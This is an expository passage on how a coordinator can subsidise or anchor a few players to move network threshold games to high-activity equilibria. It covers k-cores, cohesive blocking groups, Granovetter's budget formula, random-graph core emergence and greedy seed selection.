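# Subsidising a few players to move a network game to a high-activity equilibrium

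## The game, its equilibria and the coordinator's task

A network game is a mathematical model in which each player's payoff depends on what their neighbours in a network do. Neighbours may be friends, colleagues or trading partners. In many of these games, taking part is worthwhile only if enough neighbours also take part. A messaging service, for example, is useless to someone whose friends don't use it. With the same players and preferences, such a game can have one equilibrium in which few players are active and nobody has a reason to join, and another in which many are active and nobody has a reason to leave.

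An outside coordinator, such as a health agency, a software firm or a union organiser, cannot pay every player but may be able to pay or appoint a few. If it picks them well, the rest will follow because following has become their best choice.

### The participation game

The plainest model of this kind comes from Bhawalkar, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks*, who wanted to know how a social network can hold on to its users. Each player is either active or inactive. Activity costs $k$, a whole number that is the same for everyone, and it brings a benefit of 1 from each neighbour who is also active. If $m_i$ is the number of player $i$'s neighbours who are active, then

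$$u_i = m_i - k \ \text{ if } i \text{ is active}, \qquad u_i = 0 \ \text{ if } i \text{ is inactive.}$$

A player's best response is the choice with the higher payoff, given the others' choices. Here, that means being active exactly when at least $k$ neighbours are. With exactly $k$ active neighbours, the two choices have equal payoffs, and Bhawalkar and colleagues break the tie in favour of being active. In an equilibrium, everyone plays a best response, so every active player has at least $k$ active neighbours and no inactive player does.

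Real thresholds differ from person to person, and some are shares ("half my colleagues") rather than counts. But Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024) show in *Network Threshold Games* that any mixture of positive thresholds can be converted to a single common one. Dividing the weight of each of a player's links by that player's threshold gives a game in which everyone needs active neighbours with a total weight of one. The paper also allows for players who would be active whatever their neighbours did, by linking them to a fictitious neighbour who is always active.

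The game is tractable because its actions are strategic complements. This means that a player's gain from switching on, $u_i(1,x_{-i}) - u_i(0,x_{-i})$, never falls when some of the other players (whose actions are $x_{-i}$) go from inactive to active (Como, Durand and Fagnani, 2022, *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games*). In the participation game the gain is $m_i - k$, so it rises by one with each neighbour who joins. Games with this property are also called supermodular games.

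### The smallest and the greatest equilibrium

Strategic complements guarantee that there is an equilibrium with the fewest active players and one with the most, and two simple procedures find them.

If everyone starts inactive and players respond to the activity they see, the first to become active are those with a threshold of zero or less. Their activity may lead others to join, and no one who joins wants to switch back, because activity only grows. The process must stop, and Langtry and colleagues prove that it stops at the smallest equilibrium. If every player has the same threshold $k \geq 1$, no one becomes active, so universal inactivity is an equilibrium on any network.

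If everyone starts out active, players with fewer than $k$ neighbours leave, because activity isn't worthwhile for them even when all their neighbours are active. Their departure may leave some of their neighbours with fewer than $k$ active neighbours, so those players leave too, and this continues until every remaining player has at least $k$ active neighbours. The remaining group is the $k$-core of the network, the largest group in which every member has at least $k$ neighbours inside the group. It is the same regardless of the order in which players leave, and it is the greatest equilibrium.

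Suppose $k$ is 3 and four friends all know one another, a fifth person knows two of them, and a sixth knows the fifth and one of the four. The sixth has only two neighbours and leaves. This reduces the fifth's neighbours from three to two, so the fifth leaves as well, which shows that a player who starts with $k$ neighbours may still leave. The four friends still have three neighbours each and stay. The greatest equilibrium therefore has four active players, and the smallest has none.

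When each player's payoff rises with the activity of others, the greatest equilibrium is the best for every player and the smallest is the worst. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) give this general result in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*. If everyone prefers the greatest equilibrium, why would players need a subsidy to move there from the smallest? Bhawalkar and colleagues, following earlier game theorists, assume that players coordinate on the greatest equilibrium, and so take the $k$-core as the prediction. Langtry and colleagues support this assumption for games in which payoffs strictly rise with neighbours' activity. In these games, the greatest equilibrium is the only one that survives when groups of players can make agreements that their own members would keep. It is also the only outcome if players choose one after another, each foreseeing what later players will do.

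Those results require players to know the network and one another's payoffs, and either to reason several moves ahead or to talk to one another. Players who start inactive and only respond to what their neighbours do end up at the smallest equilibrium. A coordinator is needed to the extent that people behave in this second way, and most of the literature on seeding assumes they do.

### Cohesive groups

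In a cascade, some players start out active and the others respond one after another, and each switch may give a neighbour a reason to switch. Cascades often stop partway, and Morris (2000) shows in *Contagion* that cohesive groups stop them. He calls a group $p$-cohesive if every member has at least a proportion $p$ of its neighbours inside the group. Suppose players become active when at least a share $q$ of their neighbours are active. Then a player stays inactive as long as more than a share $1-q$ of its neighbours are inactive. If each member of an inactive group has more than a share $1-q$ of its neighbours inside the group, no member will switch first, even if everyone outside is active.

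Conversely, when a cascade stops short, each remaining player has less than a share $q$ of active neighbours, so the remaining players form a group that is more than $(1-q)$-cohesive. As Como and colleagues state the result, a starting set brings in everybody if and only if the players outside it contain no such group. When thresholds are counts, as in the participation game, the blocking groups are those in which every member has fewer than $k$ neighbours outside the group.

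Morris asked how high $q$ can be in an infinite population if some finite group is still to convert everyone. He calls this limit the contagion threshold, and it never exceeds one half. It equals one half for people along an endless line, each with two neighbours. If one active neighbour is enough, two adjacent adopters convert the whole line, but if both are necessary, a finite group can at most fill the gaps between its members. The threshold is a quarter on a square grid. Where people live in clusters of $m$ who all know each other, and each person has one tie to each of the two neighbouring clusters, it is $1/(m+1)$, so tighter clusters are harder to enter from outside.

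*On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) gives an example with six players. Player 2's neighbours are players 3, 4 and 6. Player 4 is also linked to player 5, and player 6 to player 1. Each player wants to be active when more than 60% of their neighbours are. Player 2 therefore needs at least two active neighbours, players 4 and 6 need both of theirs to be active, and players 1, 3 and 5 need their only neighbour to be active. The game has four equilibria: nobody is active, everybody is active, only players 2 to 5 are active, or only players 1, 2, 3 and 6 are active.

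The pairs {4, 5} and {1, 6} block activity from spreading in the two partial equilibria. Players 4 and 6 each have half their neighbours inside their own pair, and a player stays out if at least 40% of their neighbours are inactive. A coordinator who wants everyone active must therefore choose somebody in each pair. Choosing 4 and 6 works because player 2 then sees two active neighbours out of three and joins, after which 1, 3 and 5 each see their only neighbour active. Choosing 1 and 5 also puts one player in each pair, but no one else joins, because 2, 3, 4 and 6 form another cohesive group that contains neither 1 nor 5. A good set must include a member of every such group, including those that are not obvious from a drawing of the network.

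### Keeping activity going and starting it

Bhawalkar and colleagues quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling about people reading by lamplight. Everyone needs 100 watts to read and has a 60-watt bulb, and a neighbour's bulb is worth half one's own. If both neighbours' lamps are on, a reader gets 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts and can read. If only one is on, the reader gets 90 watts and switches off their own lamp. This is the participation game with $k = 2$.

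If ten readers sit in a circle with all their lamps on, the lamps stay on. If they sit in a row instead, readers 1 and 10 have only one neighbour each, so they switch off. Readers 2 and 9 then get only 90 watts and switch off, followed by 3 and 8, and after five rounds all the lamps are off. The 2-core of a row is empty, so the row's only equilibrium is the one with all lamps off.

Bhawalkar and colleagues propose giving an extra lamp to each of the two readers at the ends, who then keep their lights on whatever happens. They call a player who stays active in this way, through loyalty, payment or appointment, an anchor. Readers 2 and 9 now always have a lit neighbour on the outer side, so the unravelling never begins. Two anchors are enough to keep all ten lights on, and they would also be enough for a row of a thousand.

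That is the answer if everyone begins with the lamp on. If the row begins dark and the coordinator anchors the same two readers, reader 2 has one lit neighbour and one dark one, would get 90 watts by turning the lamp on, and leaves it off. So does reader 9. Readers 3 to 8 have no lit neighbours, so they leave their lamps off too. With its ends anchored, the row has two equilibria, one with ten lamps on and one with two. The anchors make the first possible, but when the row begins dark they don't lead any other reader to turn a lamp on.

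To light a dark row, the coordinator switches on some players, called seeds, at the start so that others will respond. Readers 1 and 10 must be seeds because each has only one neighbour and so can never have two lit neighbours. Moon, Bhoumik and Flesher (2025) note in *Irreversible k-Threshold Dynamics on Corona and Base-b Corona Product Graphs* that, in general, anyone with fewer than $k$ neighbours has to be in the starting set. Two adjacent readers cannot both be left unseeded, because each would wait forever for the other. At most four of readers 2 to 9 can therefore be left unseeded, so the coordinator needs at least four seeds there and six in all. Seeding readers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 works, because readers 2, 4, 6 and 8 then each have two lit neighbours and join at once. Four other sets of six also work.

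The same counting gives a minimum of $(n+1)/2$, rounded up, for a row of $n$ readers, so a row of a hundred needs 51 seeds to start and two anchors to keep going. For a circle of $n$, Moon and colleagues give the minimum as $n/2$, rounded up, so a circle of ten needs five seeds to start and no anchors to keep going. The gap between the two tasks extends beyond the lamp example. Keeping a network active only requires stopping the first departures, whereas starting one requires breaking every cohesive group of inactive players, and a sparse network with demanding players has many such groups.

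Once all ten lamps are on, the seeds at 3, 5, 7 and 9 have two lit neighbours and will keep their lamps on without support, while readers 1 and 10 need support permanently. The same campaign can therefore involve seeds, whom the coordinator can soon stop paying, and anchors, whom it must keep paying.

### What the coordinator can choose

Como and colleagues let the coordinator fix the chosen players at "active" and leave the others to respond; their example is a firm that gives its product away to selected customers. The coordinator could instead pay players to be active. In the participation game, a payment of $s$ for being active changes the payoff to $m_i + s - k$, which lowers that player's threshold from $k$ to $k - s$. A payment of $k$ has the same effect as forcing, because the player is then active whatever the others do. A player who is paid less has a lower threshold but still waits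 for at least one other player to be active. If the coordinator pays reader 2 one unit, reader 2 will become active as soon as reader 1 does.

The form of the payment matters as well as its size. Ye, Zino and Cao's (2026) tutorial on steering populations, *Awareness in collective decision-making*, contrasts placing a committed minority with raising incentives, for everybody or for a chosen few, once or over time. In its basic coordination game, a player earns 1 for each neighbour matched on the old behaviour and $1+\alpha$ for each neighbour matched on the new one. Someone with two neighbours on the new behaviour and three on the old switches when $2(1+\alpha) \geq 3$, or $\alpha \geq 1/2$. Raising $\alpha$ therefore helps a cascade spread, but it cannot start one by itself, because a player with no neighbour on the new behaviour earns $(1+\alpha) \times 0 = 0$ from adopting it, whatever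 the value of $\alpha$. A flat payment for being active can start a cascade, as can a few committed players.

Bhawalkar and colleagues limit the coordinator to at most $b$ anchors, each counting equally against the budget. This suits a coordinator who appoints people or has a fixed number of free licences. A cap on total spending instead favours players who need only a small subsidy, and it allows part payments to many players. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2019) caps the sum of the squared changes to individual incentives. One large change then uses more of the budget than several small ones that add up to the same amount, so the coordinator has a reason to spread the budget across players.

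Finally, the coordinator has to choose a target. Full activity is the natural choice when the last few players matter, but it can be costly. In the dark row, seeds at 1, 3, 5 and 7 light seven lamps, and adding reader 9 brings the total to nine. The tenth lamp takes a sixth seed, which lights no other lamp, so a coordinator content with nine needs only five seeds. Como and colleagues look for the smallest set that activates everybody, and they stress that this is a different problem from finding the widest spread that a fixed number of seeds can reach. Solving one does not solve the other. Seeds at 1, 3, 5 and 7 spread as widely as any four can, yet three of the five six-seed sets that light the whole row, including 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, leave out at least one of those four.

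### Checking a proposed set

Call a set of players sufficient if holding them active leads all the others, by their own best responses, to the greatest equilibrium. Como and colleagues mostly take that equilibrium to be the one with everybody active, and give a procedure for testing a candidate:

1. Switch on every member of the proposed set and hold them on.
2. Look for any other player who, given who is on now, would be willing to be active. Switch that player on.
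3. Repeat until nobody else is willing.
4. If everyone is on, the set is sufficient. If anyone remains off, it is not.

Two facts make this reliable. First, Neary shows that the upward run ends in the same place whatever the order of switching, after at most one switch per player, because a player who is willing to switch now will still be willing after others have joined. Second, the coordinator can ignore routes in which players switch off and on again, because Como and colleagues prove that whenever such a route leads to full activity, a route made only of upward switches does too. It also follows that adding players to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

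The cost is modest. With $n$ players and $s$ of them in the set, the procedure examines at most $n-s$ players in the first round, at most $n-s-1$ in the next, and so on, for a total of no more than

$$\frac{(n-s)(n-s+1)}{2}$$

best responses. That is 10 for the six-seed set in the row of readers. For a network of 1,000 players with 50 seeds it is 451,725, which a laptop gets through in moments. Testing the cohesiveness condition straight from its definition would mean going through every subset of the 950 players outside the set. Finding the smallest sufficient set is another matter: Como and colleagues prove that problem NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly on every network.

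A failed check also identifies the groups that block the cascade. Suppose the coordinator seeds readers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which are evenly spaced. Readers 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 each have only one active neighbour, so none of them switches and the procedure stops after six best responses. The readers still inactive form the pairs {2, 3}, {5, 6} and {8, 9}, and these pairs block the cascade. Adding one seed to each pair fixes the set but brings the total to seven seeds, one more than necessary.

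The check assumes that the seeds stay active. Como and colleagues show that if they do, and the remaining players revise in random order and can switch either way, those players reach full activity with probability one from any starting point and stay there, provided that nobody is indifferent at full activity. If the seeds can drop out, the outcome can depend on who revises first. In Neary's six-player network, suppose that players 2, 4, 5 and 6 start active but are free to stop. If player 1 revises first, player 1 joins and everyone ends up active. If player 6 revises first, player 6 sees one active neighbour out of two and drops out, and full activity can no longer be reached. At best, players 2, 3, 4 and 5 end up active, and at worst nobody does. Langtry and colleagues raise the same concern about standard models of seeding, which assume that the first adopters carry on. The problem does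 not arise for decisions that people cannot reverse, such as getting vaccinated, but it does for a standing ovation or shared software.

### Whether there is a second equilibrium to move to

A coordinator should find out whether the game has several equilibria before choosing which players to subsidise. It can do this with the two runs described earlier, one starting with nobody active and the other with everybody active. If both runs stop at the same state, that state is the only equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos report that a unique equilibrium in a supermodular game is globally stable, so best responses lead back to it from any starting point. The effect of temporary support, however large, therefore fades after the support ends. In the unaided row of readers, for example, a coordinator could seed six readers and get all ten lamps lit, but after it withdrew its support the lamps would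 go off again, starting from the ends.

The best-known family of network games with a single equilibrium is the linear-quadratic one that Galeotti and colleagues study. Activity there is a matter of degree. Player $i$ picks a level $a_i$, has a standalone return $b_i$ that does not depend on others, and has the payoff

$$a_i\Big(b_i + \beta \sum_j g_{ij} a_j\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2,$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$, and $\beta$ measures how much neighbours' activity matters. (Galeotti and colleagues also allow spillovers that do not affect anyone's choice.) The best response is $a_i = b_i + \beta \sum_j g_{ij}a_j$. If the feedback is not too strong, which in technical terms means that the spectral radius of $\beta G$ is below 1, with $G$ the matrix of link strengths, then there is exactly one equilibrium, $a^* = (I - \beta G)^{-1}b$. It is a linear function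 of the standalone returns, which are what the planner subsidises. Twice the subsidy produces twice the effect.

Suppose two linked players each have a standalone return of 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Both then choose an activity of 0.2. If a planner's subsidy raises player 1's standalone return by 0.3, player 1's activity rises to 0.6 and player 2's to 0.4, even though player 2 receives no subsidy. If the subsidy ends, both return to 0.2.

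If the payoffs stay the same but players can choose only 0 or 1, the linear-quadratic game becomes a threshold game, as Langtry and colleagues point out, with threshold $(\tfrac{1}{2} - b_i)/\beta$ in this notation. For the pair the threshold is 0.8, so each player wants to be active exactly when the other is, and the game has two equilibria instead of one. Raising player 1's return by 0.3 has no effect, since being active alone would still give a payoff of $-0.1$. Raising it by 0.4 brings that payoff to zero, so player 1 becomes active (ties go to activity). Player 2 then earns 0.1 by joining and does so. When the subsidy ends, both stay active because the other is active.

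The two games also differ in how a subsidy's effect spreads. In the continuous game, subsidising one player raises the activity of everyone directly or indirectly connected to them, with smaller effects at greater distances. In the all-or-nothing game, each player either passes the change on in full or stops it. The planner's problem therefore differs too. For the continuous game, Galeotti and colleagues find that with strategic complements and a large budget, the best plan changes each player's return approximately in proportion to their eigenvector centrality, which is higher for players whose neighbours are central. The plan sets an amount for every player rather than giving a few players a special role as seeds or anchors.

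Some all-or-nothing games also have a single equilibrium. Ye and colleagues describe public goods games, in which all players share a pool of contributions equally. If each unit contributed adds $r$ units to the pool, a contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back $r/n$, where $n$ is the number of players, whatever the others do. As long as $r$ is smaller than $n$, nobody contributes, and recruiting a hundred contributors gives the next person no more reason to join than recruiting one. Subsidised players therefore attract no followers, and the coordinator gets only the activity it pays for, and only while it pays.

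## How many players have to be paid

Suppose the coordinator can keep a fixed number of players active for as long as it likes, and pays nobody else. The number it needs is the size of the smallest sufficient set. This size depends on who sits next to whom as well as on what people want, which is why the ten readers needed six seeds in a row but only five in a circle. Como and colleagues also treat it as a measure of resilience, because a low equilibrium is harder for an outside push to dislodge when its smallest sufficient set is large. They prove that this size is hard to find, even when every player follows the majority of their neighbours. When everyone observes everyone, however, a short formula gives it.

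### When everyone observes everyone

In such a group, a crowd in a square for example, players care only about how many others are active, so the links drop out of the problem and only the thresholds remain. Let $F(z)$ be the share of players whose threshold is $z$ or less, with thresholds measured as shares of the group. If a share $r(t)$ is active now, the players who want to be active next are those with thresholds up to $r(t)$, so

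$$r(t+1) = F(r(t)).$$

This recursion comes from the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Activity starts at zero and rises until it reaches a share $r$ with $F(r) = r$.

Granovetter's main example is a riot. One person out of 100 riots whatever happens, one joins after one other person has, one after two others, and so on up to a person who waits for 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If another person who waits for two replaces the person who waits for one, the riot stops at a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical. Paying one more person to join would then be enough to bring in everyone. Granovetter applies the same model to strikes and to the adoption of birth control in Korean villages, where a subsidy is more plausible.

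Como and colleagues turn the recursion into a budget. With $n$ players, the smallest sufficient set has

$$M = \Big\lceil\, n \cdot \sup_{0 \le z \le 1} \big(z - F(z)\big) \Big\rceil$$

members. In words, find the largest gap by which $F(z)$ falls short of $z$, multiply it by $n$, and round up. (The "sup" allows for a gap that $F$ approaches just before a step without quite reaching it.)

A cascade stalls at a share $r$ below 1 only if $F(r) = r$. Since $F$ is a step function, $F(z)$ is then less than $z$ for $z$ just above $r$. The cascade therefore reaches everyone exactly when $F(z) \ge z$ for every share $z$.

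Paying a player has the same effect as lowering that player's threshold to zero. This raises $F$ by $1/n$ at every $z$ below the old threshold and changes nothing above it. Paying $s$ players therefore raises $F$ by at most $s/n$ at any $z$, so closing a gap of size $g$ requires paying at least $gn$ players.

Finally, suppose the coordinator pays the $M$ players with the highest thresholds. $F$ then rises by $M/n$ everywhere, up to a maximum of 1, which closes every gap.

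The formula can be one player too high, but never more, if people consider only the share of others who are active. In a group of five under the majority rule, it gives three, but two are enough because each remaining player then sees that two of the other four are active.

Suppose there are 100 players. Ten always join, 50 join once 30% of the others are active, and 40 join once 60% are. Let $F(z)$ be the share of players willing to join when a share $z$ is active. It is 0.1 for $z$ below 0.3, 0.6 for $z$ from 0.3 up to 0.6, and 1 from 0.6 onwards. The gap $z - F(z)$ approaches 0.2 just before $z = 0.3$ and zero just before $z = 0.6$. The largest gap is 0.2, so 20 of the 100 players have to be paid.

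If the coordinator pays 20 of the 40 most reluctant players, they and the ten who always join make 30 active players. Each of the 50 now sees 30 of the 99 others active, which is just over 30%, and joins. That makes 80 active players, and the last 20 then join too. If the coordinator pays only 19, each of the 50 sees 29 of the 99 others active, which is 29.3%, and nobody else joins.

In this example, paying 20 of the middle 50 players would also work, but that isn't true in general. Suppose instead that 45 players wait for 30% activity and 45 wait for 60%. The gaps are now 0.2 and 0.05, and the budget is still 20 players because the same paid players count towards both gaps. Paying 20 of the most reluctant group brings in everyone. Paying 20 of the middle group raises activity only to 55%, because those players would have joined anyway once activity reached 30%, so paying them doesn't help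 close the second gap.

### Why budgets work in jumps

The table shows how many players end up active at different budgets if the coordinator always pays the most reluctant players. The first group is the one described above. In the second, 10 players always join, 40 wait until 30% are active, and 50 wait until 80% are active.

| Players paid | Active in the first group | Active in the second group |
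|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 | 29 | 29 |
| 20 | 100 | 70 |
| 29 | 100 | 79 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 |

In the first group, each of the first nineteen payments adds one active player, and the twentieth adds 71. The second group has two such jumps, and each payment between them adds one player. Spending half of the necessary budget therefore doesn't produce half of the result, and a pilot with ten paid players would make the scheme look useless.

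These groups have only two kinds of follower, but Granovetter also found a jump in groups whose thresholds vary more smoothly. He gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and varied the standard deviation. The number of rioters rose gradually to six as the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100 just past that point.

Applying the budget formula to his crowds explains the leap. If everyone has a threshold of exactly 25, the coordinator has to pay 25 people. With the same average threshold but a standard deviation of 5, it has to pay about 13, with 10 about four, and with 12 just one. More spread reduces the number of payments because more people join early without being paid. Too much spread raises the number again because it also adds people who wouldn't join even if everyone else did. At a standard deviation of 40, about three in every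 hundred people are like this, and they take part only if paid.

The formula therefore needs the thresholds of the actual group. An average, or even the distribution in the wider population, is not enough. Granovetter imagines a city in which 1% of people have each threshold from 0 to 99%, and draws crowds of 100 from it at random. A crowd that matched the city exactly would need no payments. But 37% of the crowds contain nobody who will go first, and in another 14% one person starts and nobody follows, so activity ends at zero or one in about half of them.

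### What the network changes

Granovetter also simulated crowds in which friends count for more than strangers. In most of the settings he tried, the most common outcome for the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 was one rioter instead of 100. When people give some neighbours more weight than others, the distribution of thresholds alone doesn't determine the outcome, so the formula doesn't apply.

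Giving every player the same rule isolates the effect of the network. Under the majority rule, each player is active when at least half of their neighbours are. Como and colleagues work out the smallest sufficient sets under this rule for several network shapes.

On a ring of any length, one paid player is enough. Each neighbour of an active player has half of their neighbours active and so joins, and activity spreads around the ring in both directions.

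On a square grid of $n$ players, it is enough to pay the $\sqrt{n}$ players on a diagonal from corner to corner, or ten players on a grid of 100. Everyone beside the diagonal has two neighbours on it and at most four in all, so they join, and then the next diagonals do. Como and colleagues give $\sqrt{n}$ as the minimum, but on the grid of 100 it is also enough to pay the nine players on a diagonal next to the longest one. Each player on the longest diagonal then has two paid neighbours, except for the two at the corners, who have only two neighbours and need one.

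If all players have links to one another, the coordinator has to pay half of them.

These numbers differ so much because of the frontier, the set of links between active and inactive players. In *Controlling network coordination games*, Durand, Como and Fagnani (2019) use the number of links whose two ends are doing the same thing. Under the majority rule, no best response lowers this number, so the frontier never grows during a cascade. The paid players must therefore start with a frontier at least as large as that of every later stage.

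On a ring, any stretch of active players has a frontier of two links, and so does a single player. On the 10-by-10 grid, any split into halves cuts at least ten links, so the paid group needs a frontier of at least ten. This number grows with the side of the grid. In a complete network of 100 players, the frontier is $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ links when half the players are active. A paid group of 49 has a frontier of $49 \times 51 = 2{,}499$, one link too few.

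The budgets for the ring and the grid depend heavily on how players break ties. If a player needs *more* than half of their neighbours to be active, the numbers for 100 players change as follows.

| Network of 100 players | Half is enough | More than half needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 50 |
| 10-by-10 grid | 9 at most | 27 at least |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 50 | 50 |

The ring now behaves like the circle of readers, where each player waits for both neighbours. On the grid, any closed loop of unpaid players blocks the cascade, because each member has at least two inactive neighbours and at most four neighbours in total. Every loop must therefore include a paid player. If $s$ players are paid, the other $100 - s$ form no loops, so they have at most $99 - s$ links among themselves. Each paid player accounts for at most four of the grid's 180 links, so $4s + 99 - s \geq 180$ and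 $s$ is at least 27. A coordinator who expects a few payments to start a cascade along a ring or across a grid is thus assuming that people go along when exactly half of their neighbours do.

In trees, which are networks without loops, the share of players who must be paid varies a good deal, even when half is enough. Como and colleagues show that paying every neighbour of an end player always works, and they group trees with grids as networks where the smallest set that works becomes a negligible share of $n$. That is true of a star, where paying the centre is enough, but not of every tree. Suppose each player has two players below them, down to the last level. Two end players and the player above them then form a group that nobody outside can convert, so the coordinator must pay someone in each such trio, which takes a quarter of the players, rounded up, at any size.

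For random graphs, in which every pair of players has the same chance of a link, Como and colleagues conjecture that the budget is a constant share of the players. Their simulations support this in networks of up to 70 players, using a randomised search that keeps the smallest sufficient set it finds. They set the chance of a link to 0.4 in a dense version and $4\log n / n$ in a sparser one. At 70 players these give about 28 and 17 neighbours each, so even the sparser networks are densely linked. The frontier argument also supports the conjecture, because any split of such a graph into halves cuts a large share of the links, and only a large share of the players has that many links in total.

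### Holding a network that is already active

Starting activity can thus require paying anywhere from one player to half of them. The number needed to keep it going is different. Players with fewer than $k$ neighbours leave first, so the coordinator can keep everyone active by anchoring all of those players.

Paying every poorly connected player keeps everyone active on any network. No smaller set of paid players is enough, because each poorly connected player stays active only if paid. The coordinator can therefore find the number of players to pay by counting the poorly connected ones, without searching over possible sets. If the coordinator can accept some players dropping out, this number is an upper bound.

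The number of players who have to be paid can be large. In a big random graph, the number of neighbours per player follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 10, about 22% of players have fewer than eight neighbours and 33% have fewer than nine. In a network of 1,000, that means about 220 anchors (paid players) for $k = 8$ and 333 for $k = 9$.

Without anchors, everyone in such a network eventually drops out at either value of $k$. Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes, in *k-core organization of complex networks*, calculate that the highest $k$ for which a random graph has a $k$-core is about 0.78 times the mean degree (the average number of neighbours). For a mean degree of 10, the highest $k$ is 7. So when $k$ is 8, all the players drop out, even though 78% of them start with enough neighbours.

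### The sudden appearance of the core

Whether a budget well short of the headcount achieves anything depends on how close the network is to having a core of its own. Take a player who stays active and follow one of their links to a neighbour. Let $x$ be the chance that the neighbour stays too. The neighbour already has one active contact and needs $k-1$ more. In a large random graph with mean degree $c$, the number of the neighbour's other contacts who stay is Poisson with mean $cx$, so

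$$x = P\big(\text{Poisson}(cx) \geq k-1\big).$$

One solution is always $x = 0$, which means that everybody leaves. To find others, write $\lambda$ for $cx$ and rearrange:

$$c = \frac{\lambda}{P(\text{Poisson}(\lambda) \geq k-1)}.$$

When $k$ is 3 or more, the right-hand side is very large for small $\lambda$, because the chance of two or more contacts staying shrinks faster than $\lambda$. It is also large when $\lambda$ is large. Its minimum, $c_k$, lies in between, and if the mean degree is below $c_k$, the only solution is that everybody leaves. Pittel, Spencer and Wormald proved in *Sudden Emergence of a Giant k-Core in a Random Graph* (1996) that a giant $k$-core appears at this threshold, with a probability that approaches one as the network grows.

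For $k = 3$ the critical mean degree is about 3.35. Slightly below that, almost every random graph has at most a negligible 3-core. The 3-core is already large when it first appears, because $\lambda$ is about 1.8 at the lowest point of the curve. The textbook chapter *Introduction to graphs* puts its initial size at about 27% of all players. For $k = 2$ the curve is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, so the 2-core grows gradually from nothing once the mean degree passes 1.

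The picture is much like Granovetter's, except that activity falls from the top. It plots the right-hand side of the equation for $x$ against $x$, along with the 45-degree line. Below the critical mean degree, the curve lies entirely under the line, so activity keeps falling. If the mean degree is only just below critical, the curve almost touches the line, and raising the curve slightly is enough to make them meet.

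Anchors supply this lift. Ma, Hu and Zhao (2022), in *Random node reinforcement and K-core structure of complex networks*, anchor a share $q$ of the players at random, which changes the equation to

$$x = q + (1-q)\,P\big(\text{Poisson}(cx) \geq k-1\big).$$

With 8% of the players anchored and $k = 3$, the jump in activity comes at a mean degree of 3.07 instead of 3.35. With 10% anchored, activity rises smoothly with the mean degree, without a jump.

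Solving their equations for a budget of only 2% shows how much the starting point matters.

| Mean degree ($k = 3$) | Active without anchors | Active with 2% anchored at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0% | 2% |
| 3.3 | 0% | 30% |
| 3.5 | 45% | 48% |

At a mean degree of 3.0, the anchors keep almost no one but themselves at high activity. At 3.3, each anchor keeps about 14 other players there. At 3.5, the network already has a large high-activity core without the anchors, and they add three percentage points. These anchors were chosen at random, so a coordinator who chose them well could expect to do better with the same number.

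All of this assumes that everyone starts active. If the network with a mean degree of 3.3 starts inactive, the same 2% bring in almost nobody, because an inactive player needs three active neighbours before joining and hardly anyone has three anchors as neighbours.

Networks just above the critical point are fragile for the same reason. Dorogovtsev and colleagues find that, at a mean degree of 10, a random loss of about 1.2% of the players destroys the 7-core. This loss lowers the mean degree to about 9.88, the critical value for $k = 7$. The network as a whole would break into small pieces only after losing about 90% of its players.

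Anchors add much less benefit far from the critical point. Ma and colleagues also weigh the benefit of random anchors against their cost, in a random graph with a mean degree of 10 and $k = 3$, where 30% of the players first drop out at random unless they are anchors. The benefit is the growth in the largest connected group of active players, as a share of the network, and the cost is $w$ times the share anchored. It is best to anchor everyone if $w$ is below about 0.30, and nobody if it is above about 0.37. At $w = 0.31$, the best choice is to anchor 61% of the players, for a net gain of little more than 1% of the network. Anchoring a player there mainly prevents its own 30% chance of dropping out and keeps very few others active.

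The sudden core appears in networks where most players have a similar number of links. Many real networks instead have a few members with enormous numbers of links. Dorogovtsev and colleagues find no critical point in very large networks of this kind, so one would have to remove almost everybody at random to destroy any of the cores. Ma and colleagues likewise find that anchors add activity gradually in a network of 6,339 interacting proteins.

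Predictions based only on how many links each player has can also be far off. For a map of the internet's routers, Dorogovtsev and colleagues' equations gave a highest core of $k = 10$, while a direct count on the same map had found cores up to $k = 32$. They attribute the difference to a correlation their equations leave out, between the number of links a router has and the number its neighbours have. A coordinator who has the actual network should therefore find its core directly, using the run that starts with everybody active.

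That run shows whether a network has a core and how many players any given set of anchors would keep active, but not how many the best set would. For $k$ of 3 or more, Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which the best $b$ anchors keep a constant share of all players active from networks in which they keep only some fixed multiple of $b$ active. In a network just short of its critical point, a small budget may keep many players active, but no known method can quickly confirm this for every network.

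## Choosing players one at a time by marginal contribution

There are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 players out of 1,000, so a coordinator cannot compare them all. The usual shortcut, which computer scientists call a greedy procedure, is to add one player at a time, always choosing whoever helps most at that moment. It does well when each new player helps less than the one before. In participation games, though, several players often achieve something only together, and the procedure can then do very badly.

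### The greedy procedure

Let $f(S)$ be the number of players who end up active when the coordinator keeps the players in $S$ active. For a network that starts active, $f(S)$ comes from letting players leave one after another while the members of $S$ stay. For a network that starts inactive, it comes from the upward run that tests a proposed set. The marginal contribution of player $u$ to $S$ is

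$$f(S \cup \{u\}) - f(S),$$

the number of extra players who end up active, including $u$ if $u$ would otherwise be inactive. With a budget of $b$ players, the procedure is:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Compute the marginal contribution of every player outside the set.
3. Add the player with the largest one, breaking ties in any way.
4. Go back to step 2 until the set has $b$ members.

The coordinator recomputes marginal contributions after each choice because players' influence can overlap. Two people with the same friends might each bring in 30 followers alone but only 31 together, so subsidising the second adds just one follower. Each round takes one run of the game per remaining candidate, so choosing 50 players out of 1,000 takes just under 50,000 runs.

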